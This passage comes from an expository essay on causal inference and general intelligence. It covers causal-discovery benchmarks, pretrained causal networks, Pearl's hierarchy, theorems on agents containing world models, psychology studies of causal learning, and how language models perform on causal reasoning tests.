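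In simulations with linear effects, Reisach and colleagues found that variance increased along more than 94% of paths of arrows on average. They wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and then predicts each one from those before it. The program matched the best results on these benchmarks. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, NOTEARS and a similar method failed to find the true graph or even its equivalence class.

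The NOTEARS formula for loops is still correct and useful. But NOTEARS also shows how easily a benchmark can make a new idea seem more powerful than it is, which makes it harder to count the insights in AI's history.

### Pretrained networks that draw graphs

Many of the newest methods use a neural network trained on simulated causal systems. *DAG-FM* (2026) describes the usual training procedure, in which a program generates a random graph with random equations, produces a table of data from them, and trains the network to recover the graph from the table. After training on many such tables, the network can propose a graph for a new table without a fresh search. Designs differ in what they guarantee; the network in *Arrow* (2026), for example, always returns a graph without loops.

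Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 old and new methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Some systems were random, some modelled everyday processes such as hospital care, and others contained scientific formulas. The main score, F1, combines the share of a method's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that it finds, and a perfect graph scores 1. Here are the results for seven methods on observations without experiments:

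| Method | Type | Random systems | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FoundCause | Pretrained | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | Pretrained | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | Pretrained | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| GIES | Greedy search with a score | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PC | Independence tests | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | Gradual adjustment | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
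| Random order | Control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

FoundCause did best by a clear margin, but GIES, a 2012 version of greedy search that can also use experimental data, beat the other pretrained networks on average. NOTEARS scored no higher than a control that put the variables in random order, though it made fewer errors in total because it drew far fewer arrows. Li and colleagues rescaled all the data first, so its poor score fits the earlier criticism. NOTEARS also assumes linear effects, which many of the systems did not have.

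Increasing the data beyond 1,000 records helped little. On systems with 30 variables, FoundCause scored 0.43 with 100 records, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000.

On 13 tables of real data with published graphs, the ranking changed. CDFM led with 0.39, TabCausal scored 0.34 and FoundCause fell to 0.21. Li and colleagues warn that a pretrained network may do well on simulations because they resemble its training data. But when they tested types of system that the pretrained methods' documented training had not covered, those methods' lead shrank only modestly. This makes the fall on real data harder to explain. Part of it may come from errors in the published graphs, because experts drew many of them and nobody has confirmed that they are right.

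FoundCause did better in tests by its creators, Blöbaum and colleagues, with an average F1 of 0.531 on 14 real and partly simulated datasets. The best traditional method, a search called GRaSP, got 0.516, and GES got 0.505. FoundCause and GRaSP each had the highest score on three of the datasets.

Blöbaum and colleagues also tested FoundCause on 102 pairs of real variables, where the task is to tell which variable is the cause. PC and GES can't do this because the two directions are equivalent. FoundCause identified the cause correctly in 76.5% of the pairs. Adjusting for pairs from the same source lowered its accuracy to 68.4%, slightly below that of two specialised methods. The shape of the data evidently contains some information about direction, but not enough to rely on for any one pair.

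Besides the raw table, FoundCause receives 45 statistics for each pair of variables, including correlations and measures of asymmetry that researchers had already found useful. Retraining the network without these statistics lowered its F1 from 0.531 to 0.169. At this scale, at least, the network depended heavily on human insight into how to spot a cause. The reduced version had only one training run, of the same length as the original's, so more training might have made up some of the difference.

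### Pretrained networks that estimate effects

People often care less about the whole graph than about the effect of a single treatment. Other networks, also pretrained on simulated systems, estimate such effects directly. *Do-PFN* (2025) introduced one of the first and noted that an earlier attempt had handled only up to three variables.

Stith and colleagues tested three of these networks on data from a well-known job-training study. The data combined real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes, so the true effect on each person was known. The best network, CausalPFN, performed about as well as a carefully tuned T-learner, a traditional method that fits separate models to treated and untreated people and compares their predictions. CausalPFN's typical error in estimating the effect on an individual was about 1% lower than the T-learner's on one dataset and 3% higher on the other.

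CausalPFN took 18 seconds and the T-learner took 1,803. Most of the T-learner's half hour was a tuning budget that the researchers had set at 900 seconds per model, and the comparison leaves out the time someone had already spent training CausalPFN. Still, an analyst with a new dataset would get a similar answer much sooner. (Cresswell, one of the researchers, also helped to create CausalPFN.)

Do-PFN and another network, CausalFM, were much worse at estimating the average effect. Their errors were around 90% of its true size, because they predicted effects close to zero for almost everyone. CausalPFN's errors were 17% and 24%.

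The simulated data used to train a network act as assumptions about the world. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) shows that these assumptions can bias the network's estimates when real data come from a different kind of system. For instance, if most of the simulated doctors chose treatments almost at random, the network may underestimate how much sicker treated patients in a real hospital were than untreated ones to begin with.

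The exercises may also leave out useful information. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) points out that networks such as CausalPFN and Do-PFN train on only one outcome per simulated person, even though the simulator could supply that person's outcomes both with and without treatment. The networks therefore treat the two outcomes as independent, but someone who would earn a lot after job training would probably have earned more than average without it.

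### Hidden causes, experiments and the choice of variables

The job-training test was easier than a real study in one respect, because the simulation ensured that nothing outside the data affected both who received training and how much they earned. In a real study, ambitious people might be more likely both to enrol and to find good jobs, and no one can tell from the recorded data alone whether something like this has happened.

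Hidden common causes remain very hard to find. A traditional method called FCI extends PC by marking pairs of variables that may share one, and FoundCause estimates a probability for each pair. Blöbaum and colleagues hid a random 15% of the variables in their 14 datasets and tested how well each method identified the remaining pairs that shared a hidden cause. FoundCause scored an F1 of 0.087 and FCI scored 0.064. Removing the component that looks for hidden causes improved FoundCause's graphs, raising their F1 from 0.531 to 0.571.

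An experiment can settle some of these questions. If a researcher decides by coin toss who receives job training, ambition no longer affects who enrols, and any lasting difference in earnings must come from the training. Experiments can also separate equivalent graphs. A researcher can choose between A → B and B → A by changing A and seeing whether B changes.

Structure-learning methods differ in how well they use experimental data. Li and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,000 records for each system with records from interventions. On the systems with scientific formulas, TabCausal's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.53 and GIES's from 0.47 to 0.52. IGSP's fell from 0.21 to 0.16, probably because it needs more data from each intervention. These changes somewhat understate the value of experiments, since every method also had 200 fewer ordinary observations.

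All of these methods also need someone to choose the variables first. In one of Li and colleagues' everyday scenarios, about wildfire smoke in a house, the designers distinguished the true indoor pollution level from the reading on a cheap sensor, because only the true level affects people's lungs. A learner whose data included the reading but not the true level would see no hint of this distinction and might conclude that the sensor causes coughing.

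A badly chosen variable may not have a definite effect. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, one associated with more heart disease and the other with less. Two diets could both raise the total to 250 and have different effects on the heart, so do(total cholesterol = 250) has no single effect. To define the effect, a model needs a separate variable for each kind.

Yudkowsky's complaint that people do most of the thinking for logic programs also applies to PC, NOTEARS and FoundCause, which start from a table whose columns a person has already chosen. A robot with a camera would first have to work out from the pixels that burglars and alarms exist.

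## Whether general intelligence needs causal models

Bayesian networks might be a deep insight and still be unnecessary for a capable mind. Such a mind might instead learn which things tend to occur together, or learn a good response to each kind of situation. *Intelligence without representation*, a 1991 paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, defends something close to the second option. It argues that a robot can act intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them, because the world is its own best model. Pearl, by contrast, holds that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning.

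### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with an invented disease. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to it. Resistant patients always survive if they take a certain drug, and everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

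Most resistant patients also have high blood pressure, which no other patient has. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. The same facts then give very different answers at each level:

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---:|
| Seeing | How many of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74% |
| | How many of those who didn't take it survived? | 32% |
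| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
| | How many would survive if nobody took it? | 40% |
| Imagining | Of those who died without it, how many would it have saved? | 2% |

The drug looks good in the hospital's records because doctors mostly give it to the people it helps. A trial that assigned it at random would show that it does more harm than good on average. But no trial could directly answer the last question, since nobody can bring the dead patients back and treat them.

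In their causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher one. For almost any causal model, another model matches it on everything at the lower level but differs on something higher up. Here "almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

One of their examples compares two models of a treatment. In the first, one fair coin decides whether a patient gets the treatment and another decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, there are four equally common kinds of patient:

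| Gets the treatment | Recovers | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

Each combination of treatment and recovery occurs in a quarter of patients in both models, so we can't tell the models apart by observing patients, however many we observe. But if the hospital treats everyone, half of the patients recover in the first model and three-quarters in the second. The patients in the last row need the treatment to recover, but get it only when the hospital treats everyone.

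Similarly, knowing an action's average effect isn't always enough to work out what would have happened in a particular case without it. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. If a treated patient dies, the chance that they would have lived without the treatment is zero in the first case and 100% in the second.

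Causal inference is still possible, but only if researchers run experiments or add assumptions, as the methods for learning graphs do. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), Ibeling and Icard proved a related result, that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only for a negligible set of models.

The hierarchy theorem is about data and leaves open whether intelligence requires the higher levels. A program that forecasts electricity demand can do well using only observed patterns, as long as nothing disturbs them. An argument that a capable agent needs causal knowledge has to connect that knowledge to what the agent can do.

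### Coping with a changed world

Richens and Everitt made this connection in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They model the environment as a causal Bayesian network. An agent makes one decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. They ask whether the agent can still choose well after someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice under the new conditions.

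They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, which cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't try random decisions on them to see what happens. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its score, again with negligible exceptions. If the agent has small regret, its decisions are enough to work out only an approximate model. This model may miss weak causes, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret.

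The proof gives a procedure for recovering the model. As a simple case, suppose an agent has to predict whether a patient has a fever, and scores one point if it is right and none if it is wrong. In reality, 80% of infected patients have a fever and 10% of uninfected patients do. A researcher who doesn't know these numbers can find them as follows:

1. Tell the agent that every patient has the infection. It predicts a fever.
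2. Add that some patients, chosen at random, have taken a drug that removes any fever. Raise the share who took it until the agent switches to predicting no fever. This happens at 37.5%.
3. At that point the two predictions must be equally good, so half of all patients have a fever. All of them belong to the 62.5% who didn't take the drug, so the rate in that group is 0.5 ÷ 0.625, or 80%.
4. Tell the agent that nobody has the infection, and add a procedure that always causes a fever. The agent switches when 44.4% of patients have had the procedure, which implies a rate of 10% among the rest.

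The two rates differ, so infection must affect fever. If fever caused infection instead, changing who had the infection would not change the fever rate. With longer chains of causes, the researcher starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works backwards.

A researcher who sees only one of the agent's decisions at a time can use these decisions to recover the causal relations between variables that the agent may never observe. This makes the result more than a tautology, though it can sound close to one because an agent that chooses well after any intervention must know something about interventions.

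The two theorems together also limit what an agent can learn by observation alone. Observation generally can't show whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection, so an agent that only observes isn't guaranteed to cope when someone changes one of them, unless its assumptions happen to supply the direction of causation.

However, the result applies only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and with every random mixture of them, which no doctor or AI system can do. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge, but they don't say how much less. Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which suits diagnosis but rules out most tasks in which an agent moves things around.

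### Reaching many goals

A second theorem covers agents that do act on their environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as going to the kitchen, picking up a cup and bringing it back. They prove that if the agent is reasonably good at enough long goals, one can estimate all those probabilities from its choices alone.

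To see how, suppose a certain door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. A researcher gives the robot the goal of pushing the door 100 times and having it open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action. A perfect robot picks "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards, so the researcher can infer how often the door opens from the value of k where the robot switches.

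If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 steps, 0.075 for 101 steps and 0.0075 for 10,001 steps. An agent that is good at longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about its environment.

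The result doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The estimates were still fairly accurate on average, and as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the error fell at about the rate in the formula.

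This theorem requires less causal knowledge than the earlier one. A robot in a greenhouse, for example, might learn how its controls change both the temperature and the reading on a thermometer. It could then reach any achievable combination of the two without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know that only if someone interfered with one of them, for instance by breaking the thermometer. Reaching new goals in a familiar environment therefore takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed one.

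Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. Random choices make the estimates worse, but the agent must still learn how its environment works. Cifuentes also showed that the result holds even if agents succeed only at a simpler class of goals.

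In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires only that an agent do well on average. Suppose it must bet on which of two things will happen, and one has an 80% chance. If the agent's chance of winning is at least 97% of the best possible, it picks the less likely outcome at most 4% of the time. Its bets then reveal which outcome is more likely, even though it sometimes chooses at random. They reveal much less when the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

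Nayebi also worked out which of Pearl's levels this knowledge belongs to. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, an agent's choices reveal what its actions will do, but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently, even if the agent acts perfectly. When part of the environment is hidden, to perform well the agent must remember whatever its tasks depend on, but it doesn't need to track distinctions that make no difference to its goals.

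### What it means to contain a model

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone could work one out from its choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes a similarly broad view, describing the term "world model" as ambiguous and noting that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one.

Chollet's imaginary program, which looks up a good action for each situation in a vast table, would therefore qualify if the table were good enough. A researcher could calculate from its choices how often a door opens, though the program never makes that calculation. Brooks could accept all these theorems and still deny that his robots represent anything.

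A real agent couldn't store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their length. It probably needs something more compact that it can reuse for many goals, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. This argument is sensible, but it isn't part of the proofs.

The theorems therefore support only part of Yudkowsky's position. An agent that can cope with enough changes must have a good deal of information about what causes what, but it doesn't have to store that information as a graph. A neural network with no such graph in its design could satisfy the theorems just by performing well. The information the researcher recovers, such as a fever rate of 80%, is also what Hanson called content. Richens and colleagues infer that building a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it acts in, which is closer to Hanson's view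 than to the hope that a few ideas will be enough.

### How children identify causes

No person could satisfy the theorems' conditions for the real world, but people are the best example of general intelligence we have. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik studies how children learn about causes using a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. She tells the children that the blocks that set it off are called blickets, but an experimenter secretly controls the box.

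In *Children's causal inferences from indirect evidence* (2004), David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik showed three- and four-year-olds two blocks that set off the detector together. The experimenter then put the first block on alone. When it didn't set off the detector, nearly all the children said the second block was a blicket. When it did, only about half of the three-year-olds and 13% of the four-year-olds said so.

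The second block had done the same thing in both cases, so the children can't have been judging it only by how often it coincided with the music. The four-year-olds' answers look like explaining away, as when a burglar alarm has gone off and news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Suppose one block in six is a blicket and only blickets set off the detector. After the two blocks set it off together, the probability that the second is a blicket rises from 17% to 55%. If the first then works alone, the probability falls back to 17%, and if the first fails, it rises to 100%.

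A child could reach the same answers with a simpler rule, such as "the first block did it, so the second probably didn't". But this rule ignores how common blickets are. If five blocks in six are blickets, the second block probably is one too, whatever the first one does. In another experiment in the same study, four-year-olds considered how common blickets were, but three-year-olds did not.

Children can also act on what they learn. In an earlier study by Gopnik, Sobel and two colleagues, three- and four-year-olds used similar evidence to decide how to make the machine stop. In both studies, though, an adult had told the children which kind of thing was the cause and which was the effect. The children had to decide which blocks activated the machine, whereas a program that learns a causal graph from data also has to work out the direction of the arrows.

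### How adults learn from experiments

Mark Steyvers and his colleagues gave adults this harder task in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (2003). Participants saw three aliens thinking of words, and some of the aliens could read the minds of others. If two aliens often think of the same word, either may be reading the other's mind. In one experiment, participants had to choose the right graph from all 18 ways to join three aliens with one or two arrows.

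After watching the aliens, participants picked the right graph 18% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. They then chose one alien and repeatedly put a word into its mind to see which others picked it up. With this extra evidence, they were right 34% of the time.

The low score for observation is partly unavoidable. The 18 graphs fall into nine equivalence classes, so if all the graphs were equally likely, even a perfect learner with unlimited observations would be right only half the time. Participants still scored well below that limit. Their experiments were also less than ideal, and their choices suggested that they were checking the graph they already favoured more than looking for the most informative test.

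### Where people depart from the networks

A more direct test is whether people's judgements obey the Markov condition, the networks' assumption that once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. They often don't. In *Feature inference and the causal structure of categories* (2005), Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett taught students about invented categories, such as a species of shrimp in which one feature causes several others. If we know a shrimp has the cause, learning that it has one effect should not change our estimate of whether it has another. But the students thought an effect was more likely when the other effects were present.

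In *Do people reason rationally about causally related events?* (2016), Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie tested whether the students had made errors because they had seen too little data to take the graphs seriously. They let people learn the probabilities from experience, but people still violated the Markov condition and explained away too little.

One defence is that people have a different graph in mind than the one the experimenter gave them. If a shrimp has all the other expected effects, its body is probably working normally, which makes the remaining effect more likely too. A network with an extra variable for the animal's health would make the same prediction. Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman supported this explanation in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning* (2013), finding that people kept to the Markov condition better when a cause produced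 its effects through different mechanisms than when the effects shared one. Smoking, for instance, damages the lungs and the blood vessels in related ways but costs money for a separate reason.

This defence is too easy if psychologists can add a hidden variable whenever people give the wrong answer. To test it, they have to find out beforehand which mechanisms people believe in, or change those beliefs and see whether the judgements change.

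Zachary Davis and Rehder offered a different explanation in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2020). They suggested that people do use causal networks but have too little time or memory to calculate with them exactly. People imagine a few possible cases, starting with the simplest ones, where every feature is present or every feature is absent. The effects always match in these cases, so someone who considers only a few cases will think the effects are more closely related than they are. Considering more cases would bring their answer closer to the correct one.

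If Davis and Rehder are right, general intelligence can work with a rough version of Pearl's calculations, as it does in people. The Markov violations alone don't show that people use even a rough version, because someone who relied on loose associations between features would make many of the same mistakes. The blicket experiment is harder to explain by association, because children judged the second block differently although its own record was the same.

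## Whether causal structure must be built in or can be learned

A four-year-old who works out which block is a blicket may have been born looking for causes or may have learned to. Yudkowsky counted looking for causes as part of the architecture. But if any good learner acquires the habit from experience, a designer doesn't have to build it in.

People often conflate three claims: that a generally intelligent system must hold causal knowledge, such as the fact that infection causes fever; that its designer must build in a tendency to look for causes; and that the system must store what it finds as an explicit graph, as a Bayesian network does. The theorems on capable agents support the first claim, but they don't settle how an agent acquires causal knowledge or whether it stores that knowledge as a graph.

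### Learning what a cause is

Psychologists who model causal learning with Bayesian networks have mostly assumed that people are born with the general idea of a cause. Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, tested whether a simulated learner could get that idea from data instead. They gave it observations of 50 systems, each with four yes-or-no variables. In every system, one variable was an intervention, which acted from outside.

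The learner had to work out the graph for each system and, at the same time, the general laws that all the systems obeyed. Goodman and colleagues supplied eleven candidate laws, written in a simple logical language. Two of them together describe an intervention:

- Nothing in the system causes it.
- It directly affects at most one variable.

Most of the other laws were wrong, such as one under which every pair of variables is directly related. A theory was any consistent set of up to five laws, which allowed 691 theories. The language had no word for "intervention", only a blank label that meant nothing until the learner adopted laws about it.

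The learner began by treating all 691 theories as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to favour those that made its observations more probable. In most runs it found the correct theory within 30 observations per system. After about 60 observations per system, it was as good at finding the graphs as a learner that had started with the correct theory. It also tended to learn the theory before most of the graphs, an effect Goodman and colleagues call the blessing of abstraction.

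This is less surprising given that choosing one theory from 691 takes less than ten bits of information, and all 50 systems supply evidence about the same choice. Choosing one of the 543 possible graphs for four variables takes about nine bits, but the learner has to choose a graph for each of the 50 systems, and most of the evidence for each choice comes from a single system. Consistent with this, the learner did best when the researchers spread a fixed number of observations over many systems.

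Ten bits also roughly measures how little was left to learn, because the researchers had already supplied the logical language, a list of laws that included the right ones, and a procedure that checked every theory and every graph. They had also divided the world into variables and assumed that dependence has a direction and never runs in a loop.

The learner also needed a hint about when an intervention had occurred. In the main runs, an observable feature marked every intervention, much as people can feel when they have moved their own hand. Without any such feature, learning was extremely slow. But the hint didn't have to be complete, since two features that each picked out a different quarter of the interventions worked almost as well as one that marked them all.

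A designer may therefore not need to build in the concept of an intervention, which weakens the claim that the search for causes has to be innate. Most of the learner's power came from a general language for theories and a strong method of inference. Yudkowsky could fairly call both of these architecture, though they are more general than Pearl's networks. The simulation can't show whether a system needs explicit graphs, because Goodman and colleagues designed their learner to use them.

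### Repeating causes or working them out

Language models start with no laws or variables built in. They learn mainly by observing text, and according to the causal hierarchy theorem, observation alone almost never determines what an intervention would do. It would seem, then, that more text would not help.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that a language model answers a causal question correctly when its training text contained the answer, without having to infer it from data. Someone who wants to know whether altitude affects temperature can collect measurements from many mountains, or can read in an encyclopedia that the air gets colder as you climb. The encyclopedia article relies on causal inference that other people have already done. Similarly, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, and a model may have read that national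 wealth probably explains both. On this view, the model would have no way to work out the answer for two variables that nobody has written about.

Zečević and colleagues call language models "causal parrots" and conclude that they talk about causes without being causal. But most people's causal knowledge also comes from what others have told them. The explorers Burke and Wills fared badly because they hadn't been taught how to prepare nardoo safely. And by the researchers' own definition, a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right causal answer, wherever it got the fact. By that standard, a language model can hold plenty of causal knowledge and would lack only a way to add to what it has read.

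Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested that missing ability in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* They criticized earlier studies, including one by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, for treating language models as stores of causal facts. Their test, Corr2Cause, removes the facts by replacing real variables with letters.

Each question lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables and then proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it is true in every causal graph that fits the list. For example, suppose A and B both correlate with C but not with each other. C must then be a collider, a common effect of A and B, so the claim that A causes C is valid. If A and B do correlate but become independent once we know C, the same claim is invalid, because it is true in only one of the three graphs that fit.

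Only about 15% of the claims in the test are valid, so Jin and colleagues used F1 as their main score. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, while a program that called every claim valid would score 26.4.

Training models on more than 200,000 examples of the task raised the best score to 94.7. But that model's score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they replaced the variable names A, B and C with Z, Y and X. Names make no difference to a causal argument, so the model had learned more about the wording than about the argument.

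A model that doesn't find the right procedure may still be able to follow it. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) broke each Corr2Cause problem into the steps of PC, the method that learns graphs by testing for independence. They gave a model one step at a time and included its earlier answers in each new question. Five models did better this way than with ordinary prompts, and the results held up when the researchers renamed the variables. The models got the method as text in a prompt, which looks a lot like content, rather than from their design or by working it out themselves.

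### How recent models do on causal questions

Many later studies use CLadder, a program from 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's levels. A typical question contains a short story, a description of its causal graph, some probabilities and a query, such as whether a treatment would make recovery more likely.

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" in these questions with X₁ and X₂. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, not much better than guessing. Nine much larger models lost 6.7 points on average. As the parrot theory predicts, the small models' loss was especially large for vaccines and smoking, which people have written about extensively, and it disappeared for questions that originally used made-up words.

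Yu and Zhou found larger losses on two tests of everyday causal reasoning. But they replaced every noun in those tests with symbols, and a person would also struggle to say what happens when an X₁ falls on an X₂.

The models also had to answer at once, and models do much better when they can reason first. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, got 81% of CLadder questions right when it answered directly and 95% when it could reason first. GPT-5.6 Sol got 84% and 94%. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 also got 94% on questions with nonsense words and 95% on stories that contradict common sense, so it can't have been relying mainly on remembered facts about the world.

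It may have been relying on patterns in CLadder. Clarke and colleagues noticed that for many questions about a treatment's average effect, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer. The same rule would fail for the hospital that gave its intensive treatment mostly to high-risk patients, but in CLadder this mistake rarely leads to a wrong answer.

To test how well such patterns could predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. They gave it only superficial features, such as a question's length, certain words, and whether the first probability was larger than the second. It answered 87% of new questions correctly.

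Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background and the description of the causal graph from the questions. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. Even when they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They think the most likely explanation is that the models have seen CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns.

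These deletions are less telling than they seem. A sensible person who received a question without its graph would also compare the numbers, and one who received a story about smoking without any numbers would guess from general knowledge. The scores on different kinds of question, with reasoning allowed for the two GPT models, also fit the explanation rather badly:

| Kind of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
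|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average effect of a treatment | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99% | 89% | 88% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 95% | 70% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 49% | 94% | 93% |

In CLadder, the answer to a collider-bias question depends only on whether the wording is positive or negative. A model that had learned the program's patterns should find these questions the easiest, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of them wrong. On deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened under rules with no randomness, the random forest did no better than chance, while both GPT models got more than 90% right. There may be subtler patterns that a random forest can't pick up, but the GPT models are doing something besides using the patterns that Clarke and colleagues gave the random forest.

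Other results do suggest that the models' methods are fragile. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never did so after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

Clarke and colleagues also tested models on CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. When asked for one-word answers, every commercial model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48% and 53%, about the same as guessing. The random forest scored 79%, and open models trained on CLadder scored between 59% and 72%.

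Clarke and colleagues take this as proof that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But the result also counts against their explanation, because practice on CLadder evidently helps with CounterBench, and the commercial models show no sign of that benefit. It's odd that models of such different ability all score 50%. Something about the questions or the one-word format may be causing them all to fail, and asking the models to show their working would be a good way to find out.

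*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests a looser kind of reasoning, in which a model has to trace the consequences of an imagined change through several interacting mechanisms. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. All six did better on science and technology than in other fields. Stable mechanisms may make the consequences easier to predict in these subjects, but science textbooks also state more of them explicitly.

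A transformer's design contains no causal graph and no instruction to look for causes. If even part of GPT-5.5's score on CLadder reflects reasoning about causes, the model learned to reason that way in training. That would be evidence that neither the graph nor the instruction has to be built in.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's records

Answering questions about a causal graph is easier than discovering one. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied whether an agent could learn to run its own experiments purely from records of an expert's actions.

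The expert was a program that worked with five variables, A to E, joined by a new random graph each time. It first set each variable in turn and recorded what changed. It then received the goal of making one variable as large as possible and chose the best intervention. The agent, which used a transformer as its memory, learned to predict the expert's actions and took none of its own during training.

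In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the agent act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E, with the goal of maximising E. The agent earned nearly the highest possible reward. Some simple tricks would also earn a fair amount, such as repeating whichever action had produced the largest value of E, or acting on the variable most correlated with E. The agent's choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of these tricks.

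A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The expert experimented only on those five. The agent learned to do the same, including when those five had never appeared together in training.

This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem. The agent couldn't have learned from the records that D affects E, because D didn't affect E in them. It learned a procedure for finding out and then did the experiment itself. The records also showed interventions and their results, which ordinary observations don't. Textbooks that describe past experiments also contain this information, as does much of the text used to train language models. Lampinen and colleagues found that Chinchilla, trained only to predict text, could apply a strategy for experimenting to new cases when its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations.

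The agent had no built-in tendency to look for causes, but the expert did, because the researchers had programmed the expert to experiment first. So a learner may not need this tendency built in, as long as it can imitate someone who has it. For a language model, human scientists can serve as the expert. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, because he counted the habit as architecture, and here it passes from one system to another as training data.

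The experiment was small, with variables the researchers chose and an unlimited supply of expert records. It does not show how the first experimenter would get started. Goodman's learner is a partial answer because it had no expert to copy and needed only a rough signal of which events were interventions.

### Systems with the structure built in

Even if a system can learn causal structure, it might learn faster with some of that structure built in. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a program that learns to play simple video games from pixels. Its designers built in assumptions about objects and how they interact. The program, which uses no neural networks, learns the details of each game with Bayesian methods and expands its model when a game turns out to be more complicated.

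AXIOM gets 10,000 steps of practice, which would last less than six minutes at 30 steps a second. Within that limit, it learned from less experience than the neural networks its designers compared it with, and its model had roughly a tenth as many parameters. VERSES, the company that developed it, has a commercial interest in the approach.

This is decent evidence that built-in structure can reduce the amount of experience a system needs. However, Chollet's measure would count AXIOM's assumptions about objects against it, as well as its practice. Simple games also suit those assumptions, since they consist mostly of things that move and collide. It is much less obvious how to divide a contract or an illness into interacting objects.

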